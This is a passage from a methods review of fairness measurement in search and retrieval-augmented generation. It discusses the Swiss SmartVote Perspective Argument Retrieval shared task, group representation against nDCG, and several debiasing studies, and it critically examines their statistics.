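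*User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets* (Wang and Joachims, 2020) proves more generally that a ranking that is as fair as possible to groups of users can leave a group of items with no useful exposure, and that a ranking that is fair to items can leave a group of users with nothing relevant. In the paper's example, two groups of users want different things, but the items most relevant to each user group all come from the same item group and fill every place that users look at.

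They also simulated film recommendations using 100 films, 20 with Black leads and 80 with white leads. Optimising for fairness between male and female viewers gave an unfairness score of 0.193 between the two groups of films, slightly worse than the 0.186 from optimising average usefulness alone. Requiring fairness to both viewers and films reduced the score to zero and lowered average usefulness by 2%. The viewers' tastes were invented, so these figures are weak evidence about real audiences. The proof is stronger evidence that a tester has to check fairness to viewers and fairness to films separately.

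Scores for different searcher groups are also hard to compare because the groups may type queries of different difficulty. Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, point out that when most of a reranker's candidates are highly relevant, even a random order scores well. If women type such queries more often than men, their average score will be higher even if the search engine serves them no better. Karmaker and Feng therefore adjust each query's score for the expected score of a random order. When they applied this adjustment to eight ranking methods, some significant differences between methods disappeared and others appeared.

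### Who benefits from retrieval-augmented generation

When a language model turns the results into an answer, a tester can also average answer quality separately for each group. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, asked whether adding retrieval to a language model helps some groups of queries more than others. They grouped queries by characteristics of the Wikipedia article each query is about, not of the person searching or the author.

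The study built three collections, on cities, geography and military history, each with 80,000 to 117,000 documents and 144 to 245 queries. It divided the articles into four groups by each of four attributes: topic age, article popularity, article age and alphabetical position. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, wrote an article from its title or a title from its article, either without retrieved documents or with ten from one of three retrievers. The accuracy score was ROUGE-L, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much of the real text's wording appears in the output in the same order.

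Retrieval raised average accuracy in both tasks. With retrieval, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.6 to 26.1 points, and the gap in their gains ranged from 1.4 to 36.7 points. Dehghan and McDonald conclude that retrieval mostly widens the differences in accuracy, but the results for geography depend on the task.

| Task | Groups | Model | Gap without retrieval | Gap with retrieval |
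|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the article | popularity | Llama | 5.7 | 14.7 to 14.9 |
| Write the article | popularity | Gemma | 8.3 | 16.8 to 20.8 |
| Write the article | alphabetical | Gemma | 4.0 | 8.9 to 12.4 |
| Write the title | popularity | Gemma | 24.8 | 9.6 to 13.9 |
| Write the title | alphabetical | Gemma | 20.7 | 12.8 to 13.2 |

Retrieval widened the accuracy gaps between groups when the models wrote articles and narrowed them when Gemma wrote titles. The largest difference in gains, 36.7 points, occurred in a case where the accuracy gap narrowed from 24.8 to 13.9 points. This is possible only if a group that was at least 22 points behind another group without retrieval finished at least 11 points ahead of it with retrieval. A large difference in gains therefore doesn't always mean that the stronger group pulled further ahead.

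The alphabetical groups are a useful check because a title's place in the alphabet should matter little, yet their gaps are as large as the popularity gaps in the title task. With 144 queries in four groups, each average is based on about 36 queries, and the highest and lowest of four noisy averages always differ. Gaps of 10 points in this collection are therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment. The popularity gaps in the article task are stronger evidence because they are larger than the alphabetical gaps.

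Dehghan and McDonald also tested whether queries about a group get better answers when more of the retrieved documents come from that group. The correlation was positive in some settings and negative in others. Each correlation is based on only four groups, which is too few to establish a link.

### Group-aware search success

An average over all searchers can hide a group that gets nothing. Wu, Mitra and Craswell (2024), in *Towards Group-aware Search Success*, propose multiplying the groups' chances of success instead:

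$$P(\text{success}\mid q)=\prod_{g}P(\text{success}\mid q,g)$$

Suppose two equally large groups type the same query but want different things. One system satisfies each group half the time, and another always satisfies one group and never the other. Both systems have an average success rate of 0.5, but the product of the two groups' success rates is 0.25 for the first system and 0 for the second.

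A group's chance of success depends on what its members usually mean by the query and on whether they see at least one relevant result. The experiments use a geometric attention model with a 20% chance of stopping after each result.

With several queries, the order of the calculation affects the result. Suppose a system satisfies only group A on one query and only group B on another. Multiplying the groups' success within each query and then averaging gives 0, because each query fails one group. Averaging each group's success over the queries and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The first method is stricter and suits a tester who thinks every search should work for every group. The second allows good service on one query to make up for bad service on another.

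Wu and colleagues tested the measure on query suggestions from the Chinese search engine Sogou and on film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users. The Sogou logs had no demographic data, so the researchers compared active with inactive users. For films, they treated the director as the query and compared women with men. A ranker that multiplied together an item's popularity in each group did much better on the new measures than one that used overall popularity. The two rankers did about equally well on a diversity measure that ignores groups.

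Some of that advantage is built in, because the ranker and the measure both multiply across groups. Wu and colleagues also rescaled each set of results to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the improvement was. Moderate randomness in the rankings raised the scores, because items that different groups liked appeared near the top some of the time, but a large amount lowered them.

The product shrinks as the tester adds groups. If every group succeeds 90% of the time, the product is 0.81 for two groups and 0.43 for eight, so only results with the same number of groups are comparable. Wu and colleagues suggest combining users' nDCG scores with a geometric mean, which would stay at 0.90 in both cases, but they did not test this.

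## The Swiss politicians experiment

In 2024, Falk and colleagues ran the Perspective Argument Retrieval shared task, an open competition in which research teams built search systems for the same arguments and queries and submitted ranked lists. The organisers measured nDCG, group counts and a random baseline on one collection. The mix of groups whose arguments appeared in the systems' top 20s differed slightly from the mix in random on-topic lists. nDCG moved in the same direction as the group's count for some groups but not for others.

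### The arguments and their authors

SmartVote asks candidates for the Swiss parliament and voters the same policy questions, then shows voters which candidates agree with them. Candidates can add a comment to explain an answer, and these comments are the arguments in the task. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), which used SmartVote comments to train a language model, 85% of candidates have a profile and one in five voters consults the site before an election.

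Falk and colleagues kept comments from the 2019 and 2023 elections that were at least 50 characters long and written in German, French or Italian. They report about 41,000 arguments by 3,800 politicians on 266 issues. Günzler (2025) counts about 47,000 arguments and 247 questions, including translations of the same question, in *Exploring Large Language Models in Argument Retrieval for Content- and Demographic-Relevance*, a thesis that grew out of one team's entry. The organisers' training and test sets contain at most 149 different issues, so their figure of 266 probably includes translations too.

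Each argument comes with its author's gender, age group, residence (city or countryside), civil status, religious denomination and political attitude. It also lists the author's priorities among eight political issues, such as law and order or an open foreign policy. SmartVote infers these priorities from the questionnaire, and an author can have several. Most authors are men, and most live in the countryside.

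There were three test sets:

- **2019 election:** 15 issues and about 6,000 arguments.
- **2023 election:** 62 issues and about 13,000 arguments, with new subjects such as Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.
- **Readers:** 27 issues from 2023. For each issue, 22 crowd workers saw 20 arguments and picked those they found relevant. They tended to pick arguments by politicians who shared their political attitude and priorities.

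The number of queries in the 2023 set is uncertain. Günzler counts 40, and Maurer, Romberg and colleagues (2024) count 39 in *GESIS-DSM at PerpectiveArg2024*. If 40 is right, the standard error of an average group count is about 0.31 arguments, not the 0.25 calculated earlier for 62 queries.

### Three kinds of query

The teams could enter three scenarios. In the first, the query is just an issue, such as whether the state should do more to integrate foreigners, and every argument on that issue is relevant. In the other two, the query also names an attribute, such as "female" or "aged 18–34", and only on-topic arguments by matching authors are relevant. Systems can read the authors' profiles in the explicit scenario but have to infer the attribute from the text of the argument in the implicit one.

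Six teams took part, and the organisers added two baselines. BM25 matches keywords. SBERT is an embedding retriever that uses a multilingual model trained to recognise paraphrases. All six teams also used SBERT for their first search and then added steps of their own:

- **Twente** reranked the first 50 results with a model that reads the query and the argument together.
- **Sövereign**, Günzler's team, had a language model score the first 50 results.
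- **GESIS**, the team of Maurer and colleagues, used a classifier based on writing style.
- **turiya** combined several embeddings and trained two relevance classifiers.
- **xfact** retrained SBERT and used arguments written by a language model to look for varied results.
- **boulderNLP** did not publish a description.

The table shows nDCG, averaged over the four cutoffs, for SBERT and the best team.

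| Scenario | Test set | SBERT | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 2019 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| No attribute | 2023 | 0.855 | 0.936 |
| No attribute | readers | 0.637 | 0.944 |
| Explicit | 2019 | 0.222 | 0.895 |
| Explicit | 2023 | 0.148 | 0.823 |
| Explicit | readers | 0.406 | 0.798 |
| Implicit | 2019 | 0.202 | 0.213 |
| Implicit | 2023 | 0.136 | 0.149 |
| Implicit | readers | 0.409 | 0.655 |

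The large gains in the explicit scenario come mostly from a simple filter. Most teams discarded every argument whose author did not match the query. The SBERT baseline instead added the profile to the argument's text and relied on the embedding to capture the match.

In the implicit scenario, the systems hardly responded to the requested attribute. Günzler found that 18.2% of arguments match the attribute in an average 2019 query and 13.4% in an average 2023 query, so a list of on-topic arguments chosen without regard to the author would score roughly 0.18 for 2019 and 0.13 for 2023. The best teams scored 0.213 and 0.149.

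### Equal nDCG, different group shares

In the 2019 scenario with no attribute, six of the eight systems, including the unmodified SBERT baseline, had an nDCG between 0.979 and 0.999. Each issue had about 400 relevant arguments, so nDCG could barely distinguish the systems.

Günzler's thesis also gives rKL, which is lower when the groups' shares in a list are closer to their shares in the corpus.

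| System | 2019, no attribute: nDCG | rKL | 2023, no attribute: nDCG | rKL | 2019, explicit: nDCG | rKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sövereign | 0.999 | 0.143 | 0.895 | 0.135 | 0.878 | 0.181 |
| Twente | 0.987 | 0.142 | 0.936 | 0.115 | 0.895 | 0.181 |
| SBERT | 0.986 | 0.125 | 0.855 | 0.118 | 0.222 | 0.139 |
| BM25 | 0.651 | 0.121 | 0.737 | 0.122 | – | – |

Twente and SBERT differ by 0.001 in nDCG on the 2019 issues, but Twente's rKL is 14% higher. BM25 has by far the worst nDCG and the lowest rKL. On the 2023 issues, however, Twente has both the highest nDCG and the lowest rKL.

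These rKL differences are suggestive at best. The organisers did not publish rKL for random lists, which would also score above zero. rKL compares each list with the whole corpus rather than the relevant pool, so it also reflects which groups write about which issues. Günzler adds that a high value can mean either that a list favours the majority or that it gives minorities more room.

Across all results, Falk and colleagues report a correlation of 0.13 between relevance and rKL. If systems with better relevance also had more proportional lists, the correlation would be negative, ideally −1. With a correlation of 0.13, nDCG predicts almost nothing about proportionality.

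The figure depends on which results it includes. The averages in Günzler's thesis, which cover fewer systems, give about 0.29. A paragraph that Falk and colleagues cut from the published paper but left in its source file gives 0.20 to 0.30. All of these figures mix the three scenarios, and the explicit scenario raises them. A system that filters for left-wing authors improves its nDCG, but its list will probably also differ from the corpus in age, residence and priorities.

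The organisers' diversity score, α-nDCG, depended much more on relevance. It works like nDCG but gives less credit to a relevant argument if its author's group has already appeared. In the 2019 scenario with no attribute, it was 92% to 94% of nDCG for every system except BM25, so it ranked the teams in almost the same order. Günzler found one exception on the same issues, in which reranking with a language model left nDCG at its maximum for the top 4 results but lowered α-nDCG.

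### Comparing the top 20 with random draws

For the bias analysis, Falk and colleagues used the queries of the implicit scenario:

1. For each query, they drew 20 arguments on the right issue at random, ignoring the requested attribute. They did this with ten different random seeds.
2. They counted how many of the 20 came from each group and averaged the counts.
3. They counted the groups in each system's top 20 and compared the two counts. The paper calls the result a "standard deviation", but it has a sign, so it is evidently the representation deviation.
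4. They calculated nDCG for each group, for the systems and for the random lists, and compared those too.

The table summarises what the organisers found in the 2019 and 2023 test sets.

| Attribute | Group counts compared with random lists | nDCG by group compared with random lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Most systems show fewer men, by no more than one argument | Men's advantage shrinks in all systems; women's score improves in 2019 but not in 2023 |
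| Age | All systems favour younger authors, especially in 2023 | Younger groups lose less or even gain; ages 50–64 do worst |
| Political attitude | Some groups gain in one year and lose in the other | Some systems improve for left-wing groups and others get worse |
| Priority issues | Teams differ widely | All systems do badly for law and order; other results only partly follow the counts |
| Residence | Systems split in 2019; all show fewer rural authors in 2023 | Small changes, including slight gains for city authors in 2023 |

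In 2019, one team's system showed slightly more arguments by men than expected by chance, while most of the others, including SBERT, showed fewer. A difference of one argument is small for a single reader, but it can reflect a nontrivial preference. If men wrote 70% of the relevant arguments but 13 of the top 20 instead of the expected 14, each woman's argument was about 26% more likely to be chosen than each man's.

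The clearest comparison by age is between authors aged 35–49 and those aged 50–64. The two groups wrote roughly the same number of arguments, but the younger group was better represented in 2019. The older group also had the worst nDCG.

**Political attitude.** Authors in the centre-conservative group were over-represented in 2019 and under-represented in 2023. The organisers attribute this to the change of topics. For that to be the cause, the new topics would have to change which authors' wording the retriever ranks higher. A change in who writes about the topics could not explain it, because that would change the random lists in the same way. With only 15 issues in 2019, chance is another plausible explanation.

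The systems exaggerated the corpus's imbalance for left-wing conservatives in both 2019 and 2023. For left-wing authors between conservative and liberal, they reduced the imbalance in 2019 and exaggerated it in 2023.

Some teams retrieved more authors who prioritise law and order, a liberal society or an open foreign policy, and others retrieved far fewer. An author's priorities are likely to show in the wording of an argument, which can affect how a retriever ranks it. Some teams had also trained classifiers on the 2019 data to predict these priorities.

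### Where counts and nDCG part

The nDCG of individual groups did change. Men's scores moved relative to the baseline in every system, and older authors' scores fell behind those of younger ones. The shared task therefore supports a claim only about the ordinary nDCG of the whole list, which was nearly the same for most systems on the 2019 issues whatever their group shares. It does not support the claim that representation can shift while every group's nDCG stays the same.

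For age, the two measures agree. Systems that show fewer older authors also have lower nDCG for them, as expected when a group's nDCG depends largely on its share of places in the results.

Showing more authors who prioritize an open foreign policy did not raise every system's nDCG for that group. Some systems also showed more law-and-order authors than chance would, but all of them had low nDCG for that group.

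One likely reason is that the two measures use different queries. The count seems to cover the lists for all queries, while a group's nDCG depends on the queries that name it. A system could show more arguments from foreign-policy enthusiasts overall without showing more of them to the users who ask for that group. It could also place the extra arguments near the bottom of the list, where they add little to the score.

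Off-topic results may explain more of the disagreement, at least in 2023. The random lists contain only on-topic arguments, but the systems' lists also include off-topic ones. With no attribute in the query, SBERT's precision was 0.983 in 2019 and 0.848 in 2023, which means about 0.3 and 3 off-topic arguments in a top 20. The 2023 figure is larger than the largest gender deviation.

Off-topic results also lower the larger group's nDCG by more points, as in the earlier example of a group-blind system. If men wrote 70% of the relevant arguments, SBERT's 2023 losses would lower men's nDCG by 0.10 and women's by 0.04, which would look like a reduced advantage for men.

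The same effect could explain why women's scores improved in 2019 but not in 2023. Falk and colleagues suggest instead that SBERT's training data covered more of the 2019 topics and that the model had learned differences in how men and women frame them, but they did not test this. The age result is harder to attribute to off-topic results, because these should lower the scores of two equally sized groups by about the same amount.

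### How firm the deviations are

The organisers report no significance tests or confidence intervals for any of the deviations. The random baseline is precise because it uses ten draws for each of many queries. The main weakness is that the experiment covers too few issues.

Maurer and colleagues count 2,358 test queries with attributes for 2019, but these all concern the same 15 issues, in three languages and with different attributes. Treating the queries as independent would give a standard error of about 0.04 arguments, and a deviation of one argument would look overwhelmingly significant. The standard error calculated earlier for 15 independent issues is 0.52, which makes the same deviation only borderline significant, even before allowing for politicians who write about several issues.

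Repeated texts add to the problem. Maurer and colleagues found that about 11% of the arguments in the 2019 collection have exactly the same wording as an argument by someone with a different profile. An embedding retriever gives identical texts identical scores, so it will tend to rank the copies together, and one high-ranking text could bring several authors into the top 20.

The finding that "all systems" favour younger authors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every team started from SBERT and the systems were therefore not independent tests. With no attribute in the query, the GESIS system was just SBERT, and in the implicit scenario for 2019 its nDCG was the same as the baseline's, 0.202. The skew could be specific to that one embedding model, which was already old in 2024. Whether newer embedding models share it is an open question.

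The queries themselves could also have caused the shift away from men. Some of them ask for women, and a system that matched those queries would return more women than a random draw. This effect is probably small, since the requested attribute hardly affected the results and only a few of the roughly 50 attribute values concern gender.

The paper's abstract can also mislead. It describes the systems as biased towards the majority group, but the analysis finds that most of them returned a slightly smaller share of men than random draws from the pool. Both statements can be true because men still fill most of the places.

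The table of final results needs care for two reasons:

- **Mixed scales.** It lists rKL as 16.7 for Twente and 0.136 for SBERT. The nine scores in Günzler's thesis average 0.167 and 0.136, so the organisers evidently multiplied some entries by 100 and not others. The real gap is 23%, and most of it comes from the explicit scenario.
- **Missing entries.** The overall nDCG counts a scenario that a team skipped as zero. boulderNLP's 29.2 is the sum of its three scores divided by nine. On the three tests it entered, its average was 87.6.

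### Style, content and the author's group

The teams' papers offer some evidence on why a retriever might favour a group. Maurer and colleagues clustered the SBERT vectors of the 2019 collection and checked whether the clusters matched the authors' groups. They used the adjusted Rand score, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.1 or less for every author attribute and higher only for the topic of the argument. Arguments by women and men, or by young and old, therefore do not form separate clusters in these vectors. There could still be a small skew, because a slight preference is enough to produce a deviation of one argument in 20.

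They then looked at style in about 22,000 German arguments. Author attributes explained 16% of the variation in the use of long words, 14% in sentence length and 13% in a readability index. Liberals, for example, used fewer long words than conservatives. Author attributes explained less than 5% of the variation in grammatical features, such as the share of pronouns. The researchers acknowledge that some of these differences in style may reflect the topic or the position an author was defending.

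The researchers conclude that differences between groups may be "a matter of style", but their retrieval results only weakly support this. They trained a style classifier to decide whether an on-topic argument came from the requested group. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.60 on a roughly balanced test, where guessing would give about 0.50. In the implicit scenario, using the classifier left nDCG unchanged at 0.202 for 2019 and raised it from 0.136 to 0.139 for 2023. Only the readers' test set showed a clear gain, from 0.409 to 0.471. Reranking by content, using arguments that a language model wrote in the voice of each group, worsened results on all three test sets.

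*XFACT Team0331 at PerspectiveArg2024* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to make the results more varied in content. On the 2019 issues with no attribute, its relevance score was lower than SBERT's, 0.904 against 0.986. Its α-nDCG was 93% of its nDCG, the same proportion as SBERT's, so more varied content did not bring in a clearly more varied set of authors. This fits the finding that content and author group are only loosely connected in this collection.

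Günzler's thesis tested whether a language model could do better at recognising authors. Mixtral 8x7B scored how well each of the first 50 arguments returned for a query fitted the requested attribute. Reranking by these scores improved nDCG in the 2019 set, made little difference in the 2023 set and left it slightly below the SBERT baseline in the readers' set. On average, only about 8 of the 50 arguments would have had a matching author, which limited what any reranker could achieve. Günzler also reports that the Twente team tried to predict attributes from the text. Filtering by predicted gender lowered performance, while filtering by predicted priorities raised it.

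These results suggest that a retriever's rankings are more likely to depend on a politician's priorities than on gender, which is consistent with the wide differences between teams on priority issues. The results don't explain the age skew. Older authors may write in a style that SBERT places further from the short, plain questions used as queries, but none of these papers tested that.

Günzler reports rKL and α-nDCG but does not repeat the group counts or add significance tests. The data for both are available in the dataset record *Perspective Argument Retrieval* (2024), which covers all three test sets with their labels. A researcher could run newer embedding models on the no-attribute queries, remove duplicate texts and off-topic results, and apply the label-shuffling test described earlier.

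## What experiments on other systems found

Every team in the Swiss task started from the same embedding model, and the clearest result there is based on 15 issues. Experiments with other retrievers and collections can test whether nDCG and group representation diverge there too. Few of these experiments count authors. Some count the people or places that documents are about, some classify publishers by political leaning, and others count only the gendered words in the text.

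### Better rankings with almost the same AWRF

*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* covers the widest range of ranking quality. It tested six rerankers on English Wikipedia articles from the 2022 TREC Fair Ranking Track. Three of the six write out their reasoning before ranking. Each reranker reordered the first 500 results of a search, and the researchers scored the new top 10.

When the queries were lists of keywords, BM25 had an nDCG of 0.247 and an AWRF of 0.338. A reranker called RankZephyr raised nDCG to 0.567, but AWRF barely changed, at 0.333. Rewriting the keywords as an ordinary phrase, without a reranker, raised BM25's nDCG to 0.540, with an AWRF of 0.336. The researchers also used the relevance labels to build an artificial starting list with plenty of relevant articles for the rerankers to choose from. Two rerankers then reached a perfect nDCG of 1.000, with AWRF scores of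 0.345 and 0.350. AWRF stayed between 0.333 and 0.353 in all these tests.

For the real searches, equivalence tests showed that reranking changed AWRF by less than 0.05. The researchers reached the same conclusion for the top 20.

A margin of 0.05 is wide for this measure. Suppose the target share of exposure for women is 30%, and a reranker cuts their actual share from 30% to 10%. AWRF for gender then falls from 1 to 0.953, which is within the margin.

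The overall score is probably even less sensitive, because it covers eight attributes, including gender, occupation, geography and an article's popularity. The paper doesn't explain how the score combines them. The most likely method is to compare the list with the target across combinations of attributes, such as popular articles about female athletes in Europe. Ten articles can represent at most ten combinations, so the score would be low for any list.

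For example, suppose the target is spread evenly over 60 combinations, half of them for women. Any ten articles from ten different combinations would have an AWRF of 0.34, so a list of ten women, a list of ten men and a list with five of each could all get the same score. The real target is not spread this evenly, but the example shows how a top 10 could change its gender mix without changing the overall AWRF.

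Scores for single attributes are more informative. The paper reports them multiplied by nDCG, so the last two columns of this table show those values divided by nDCG, which gives approximate AWRF scores. All the rerankers started from the artificial list.

| Ranking | nDCG@10 | AWRF, all attributes | AWRF, gender | AWRF, alphabetical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 0.886 | 0.352 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
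| RankLLaMA | 0.825 | 0.345 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | 0.923 | 0.350 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| RankZephyr | 0.972 | 0.353 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Rank1 | 0.996 | 0.348 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| ReasonRank | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| MonoT5 | 1.000 | 0.345 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The four rerankers with the highest nDCG moved the gender mix away from the target, but the overall score hardly changed. MonoT5's gender score fell by 0.08, which is more than the margin in the equivalence tests.

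Part of that fall may be unrelated to gender, because MonoT5's score for alphabetical position also fell, by 0.03. The remaining 0.05 is the better estimate of any gender-specific effect. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance, and AWRF doesn't show whether women or men lost exposure. The experiment is good evidence that nDCG can quadruple while overall AWRF stays the same, but it gives little reason to think the gender mix stayed the same.

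Scores were lowest for geography (the place an article is about), with AWRF between 0.82 and 0.88 for every ranking in the table. The researchers suggest that the text often doesn't mention the place, so a reranker that reads only the text cannot account for it. They also note that none of the six rerankers had any training in fairness and that the prompts didn't mention it.

### Fewer gendered words at similar quality

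Other researchers have deliberately changed representation and measured the effect on ranking quality. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, used 215 web queries, such as "how important is a governor?", for which two experts agreed that gender bias in the results would be a social problem. They scored the top 10 results for each query with NFaiRR, the word-based neutrality score described earlier.

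The random baseline is the expected score of a random ordering. It depends only on the average neutrality of the pool, because every rank has the same expected neutrality. For the 200 passages that BM25 retrieved for each query, this baseline was 0.948. Eight ordinary rankers scored between 0.782 and 0.854, so they all put more one-sided passages in the top 10 than a random ordering would.

This doesn't prove that the rankers preferred gendered text, because the 200 candidates included many irrelevant passages. A passage about what a governor does may be more likely to contain "he" than one that only shares a word with the query. The gap depends heavily on which queries are used. On a second set of 30 queries, the baseline was 0.987 and the same rankers scored between 0.967 and 0.988.

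To reduce the bias, Rekabsaz and colleagues retrained two small rankers based on BERT, an early language model:

1. The ranker turns a query and a passage into one vector and predicts relevance from it.
2. A second classifier tries to work out from the same vector whether the text is gendered.
3. Training rewards the ranker for predicting relevance and for making the second classifier fail.

They saved 160 versions of the smaller ranker and 80 of the larger one, with different amounts of training and different penalties for gender information. They then chose among these versions according to the weight they gave neutrality and nDCG. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant loss of nDCG.

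| Priority when choosing a version | Two-layer ranker: neutrality | nDCG@10 | Four-layer ranker: neutrality | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranker | 0.850 | 0.211 | 0.854 | 0.252 |
| Mostly nDCG | 0.888 | 0.212 | 0.900 | 0.258 |
| Equal | 0.904 | 0.203 | 0.900 | 0.258 |
| More weight on neutrality | 0.914 | 0.193 | 0.909 | 0.240 |
| Only neutrality | 0.915 | 0.173* | 0.931 | 0.197* |

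With equal priorities, the four-layer ranker closed about half of its gap to the random baseline, and its nDCG rose slightly. But the version with the highest neutrality lost more than a fifth of its nDCG.

A row without an asterisk can still include a drop in nDCG. The two-layer ranker's nDCG fell from 0.211 to 0.193, a loss of 9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers ran no equivalence tests, so the best evidence that nDCG was not reduced comes from the versions whose scores did not fall.

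They also tried the reverse, improving quality without regard to gender. They moved every passage labeled "relevant" to the top of its list, which is the best possible reordering for nDCG. On the 215 queries, this changed no ranker's neutrality score by more than 0.024.

Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Orthogonality of Bias and Utility in Ad hoc Retrieval*, left the ranker alone and changed the query. They adapted a standard technique that runs a search, takes informative words from the first results, adds them to the query and searches again. Their version first reorders the results by

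$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{relevance}-\lambda\cdot\text{gender bias}$$

so that the extra words come from less gendered documents. For the query "symptoms of heart attack", the standard technique added the word "women" and theirs did not. A searcher who wanted to know about women's symptoms might not consider that an improvement.

The experiments tested the method on 700 queries across four TREC collections. The first bias score in the table is based on how often gendered words occur in the top 10. The second uses a different word list, which the method did not use to choose its words.

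| Collection | Standard technique | Less gendered version | Change | Change on the second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (news) | 0.61 | 0.43 | −30% | −24% |
| Gov2 (government sites) | 0.39 | 0.18 | −54% | −29% |
| ClueWeb09 (web) | 0.22 | 0.14 | −36% | −43% |
| ClueWeb12 (web) | 0.42 | 0.23 | −45% | −35% |

Every reduction in bias was statistically significant, although on ClueWeb09 bias fell for 57% of queries and rose for 25%. Quality did not change significantly on any collection. It was measured by mean average precision, which rewards relevant documents near the top and, like nDCG, ignores who wrote them. Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that reducing bias need not reduce quality. This result is firmer than one from a single dataset because the study used four collections and an independent bias score, but it has no equivalence tests either.

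Both studies are from 2021 and used either keyword search or very small language models, so they are weak evidence about the much larger embedding models in use today. NFaiRR also scores each document separately, as Abolghasemi and colleagues objected, so a ranker could raise its NFaiRR score by favoring passages that mention neither gender.

### Lists that look balanced because they are off topic

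Search results can also become more balanced because the ranking has become less accurate. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied word vectors, which many retrievers use. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax, but a politician's choice of term reveals their political side. Ordinary word vectors combine a term's subject with its political association, so a search that uses one party's vocabulary may favour that party's publications.

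Researchers trained a model to split each vector into one part for the subject and another for the political connotation. They then searched a collection of articles from 383 news outlets with 410 queries, about half in left-leaning vocabulary and half in right-leaning. With ordinary vectors, 57% of the top 100 results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. When they used only the subject part, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets were almost equally represented.

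The researchers judged the top 10 results by hand for ten queries. Precision fell sharply, from 0.78 with the ordinary vectors to 0.37 with the subject vectors, or from about eight relevant articles in ten to about four. If a similar share of the top 100 was off topic, some of the new balance may have come from articles unrelated to the query.

Over the top 100, Webson and colleagues' diversity score, α-nDCG, rose from 0.915 to 0.944 even though precision halved. The score covered 410 queries, but people had judged the results of only ten, so it must have measured the mix of political leanings without accounting for relevance. The researchers acknowledge the loss of precision and suggest that better training labels might reduce it.

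A study from Amazon found the opposite change, with results that were better targeted but came from fewer kinds of author. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, used more than 10,000 documents from forums where online sellers discuss fees, policies and complaints. A language model split each post by topic and labelled the opinion and the author. For 48 questions, the researchers compared the top 20 results from the labelled collection with those from the original posts.

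| Top 20 results | Original posts | Labelled posts |
|---|---|---|
| Results that mention the topic | 24.8% | 35.4% |
| Business-size categories present | 78.3% | 68.1% |
| Experience categories present | 81.2% | 75.6% |

The last two rows show coverage, the share of categories with at least one document in the list. A list with 19 large businesses and one small one covers both categories, so coverage is a much weaker test than a group count.

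Coverage fell overall but rose when Agrawal and colleagues counted only results that mentioned the topic. Among those, the labelled collection covered 9.6% more business sizes and 31.6% more levels of experience than the original. In a second test, on 6,256 reviews of three hotels, coverage among on-topic results was also higher, by 12.5 to 29.4 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the original collection looked diverse only because it returned so many irrelevant posts.

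Some of the on-topic gain would have happened by chance, because longer lists of on-topic documents tend to cover more categories. The original posts supplied about five on-topic results per list and the labelled ones about seven. If there were five equally common categories, five random documents would cover 67% of them on average and seven would cover about 79%, a relative rise of 18%. That is more than the gain for business size and less than the gain for experience. A random baseline with the same number of on-topic documents would show how much of each gain came from the new labels.

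The results also depend on the length of the list. The deficit in business-size coverage was 12 percentage points for the top 10 results, 10 points for the top 20 and 1.5 points for the top 60. It shrinks because a long enough list covers nearly every category whichever method produces it.

Off-topic documents can therefore bias a comparison in either direction. They make a list's mix of groups more like that of the whole collection, which may be closer to the target than the relevant pool's mix or further from it. This may have happened in the Swiss task's 2023 results. Counting groups only among relevant results avoids the problem, provided that the baseline draws the same number of relevant documents.

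### Do better systems also produce fairer lists?

The experiments so far changed one system at a time, whereas a shared task allows comparison of systems that many teams built for the same queries. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* analysed 21 entries to Touché 2020, a competition to find arguments on controversial questions. The two groups were arguments for and arguments against, and each side's target share was its share of the arguments that judges had marked relevant. The teams had optimised only for relevance and argument quality.

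The study ranked the 21 systems by nDCG@5 and by rKL@5 and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Tau was −0.27. A lower rKL means a fairer ranking, so systems with higher nDCG had a slight tendency to be fairer. In about 63% of pairs, the system with the higher nDCG also had the lower rKL, compared with the 50% expected if the two scores were unrelated.

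The correlation was not statistically significant, but 21 systems are too few to rule out a moderate one. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.04. Tau was −0.26 with rRD but only −0.08 with rND, so the result also depends on the measure. In the Swiss task, the correlation was positive, at 0.13. Neither result supports using nDCG to predict which system will represent groups best.

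In the same study, the researchers then removed quality from the comparison by making every argument equally relevant. They generated all 32 possible orders of five arguments, each either for or against. Because nDCG cannot distinguish these lists, they used α-nDCG, which can, and compared it with rKL under different targets.

The two measures largely agreed when the target was an equal split (tau = −0.84), but tau was only −0.17 when one side had written four-fifths of the relevant arguments. The α-nDCG scores were the same in both cases because α-nDCG has no target, so a tester who wants proportional representation cannot use α-nDCG as a substitute for a count.

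In *Algorithmic Bias*, Wilkie and Azzopardi measured how easily each document can be found. They ran several hundred thousand automatic two-word queries and defined a document's retrievability as the number of queries that bring it into the top 100. Bias in this sense is zero when every document has the same retrievability and high when a few documents take most of the places.

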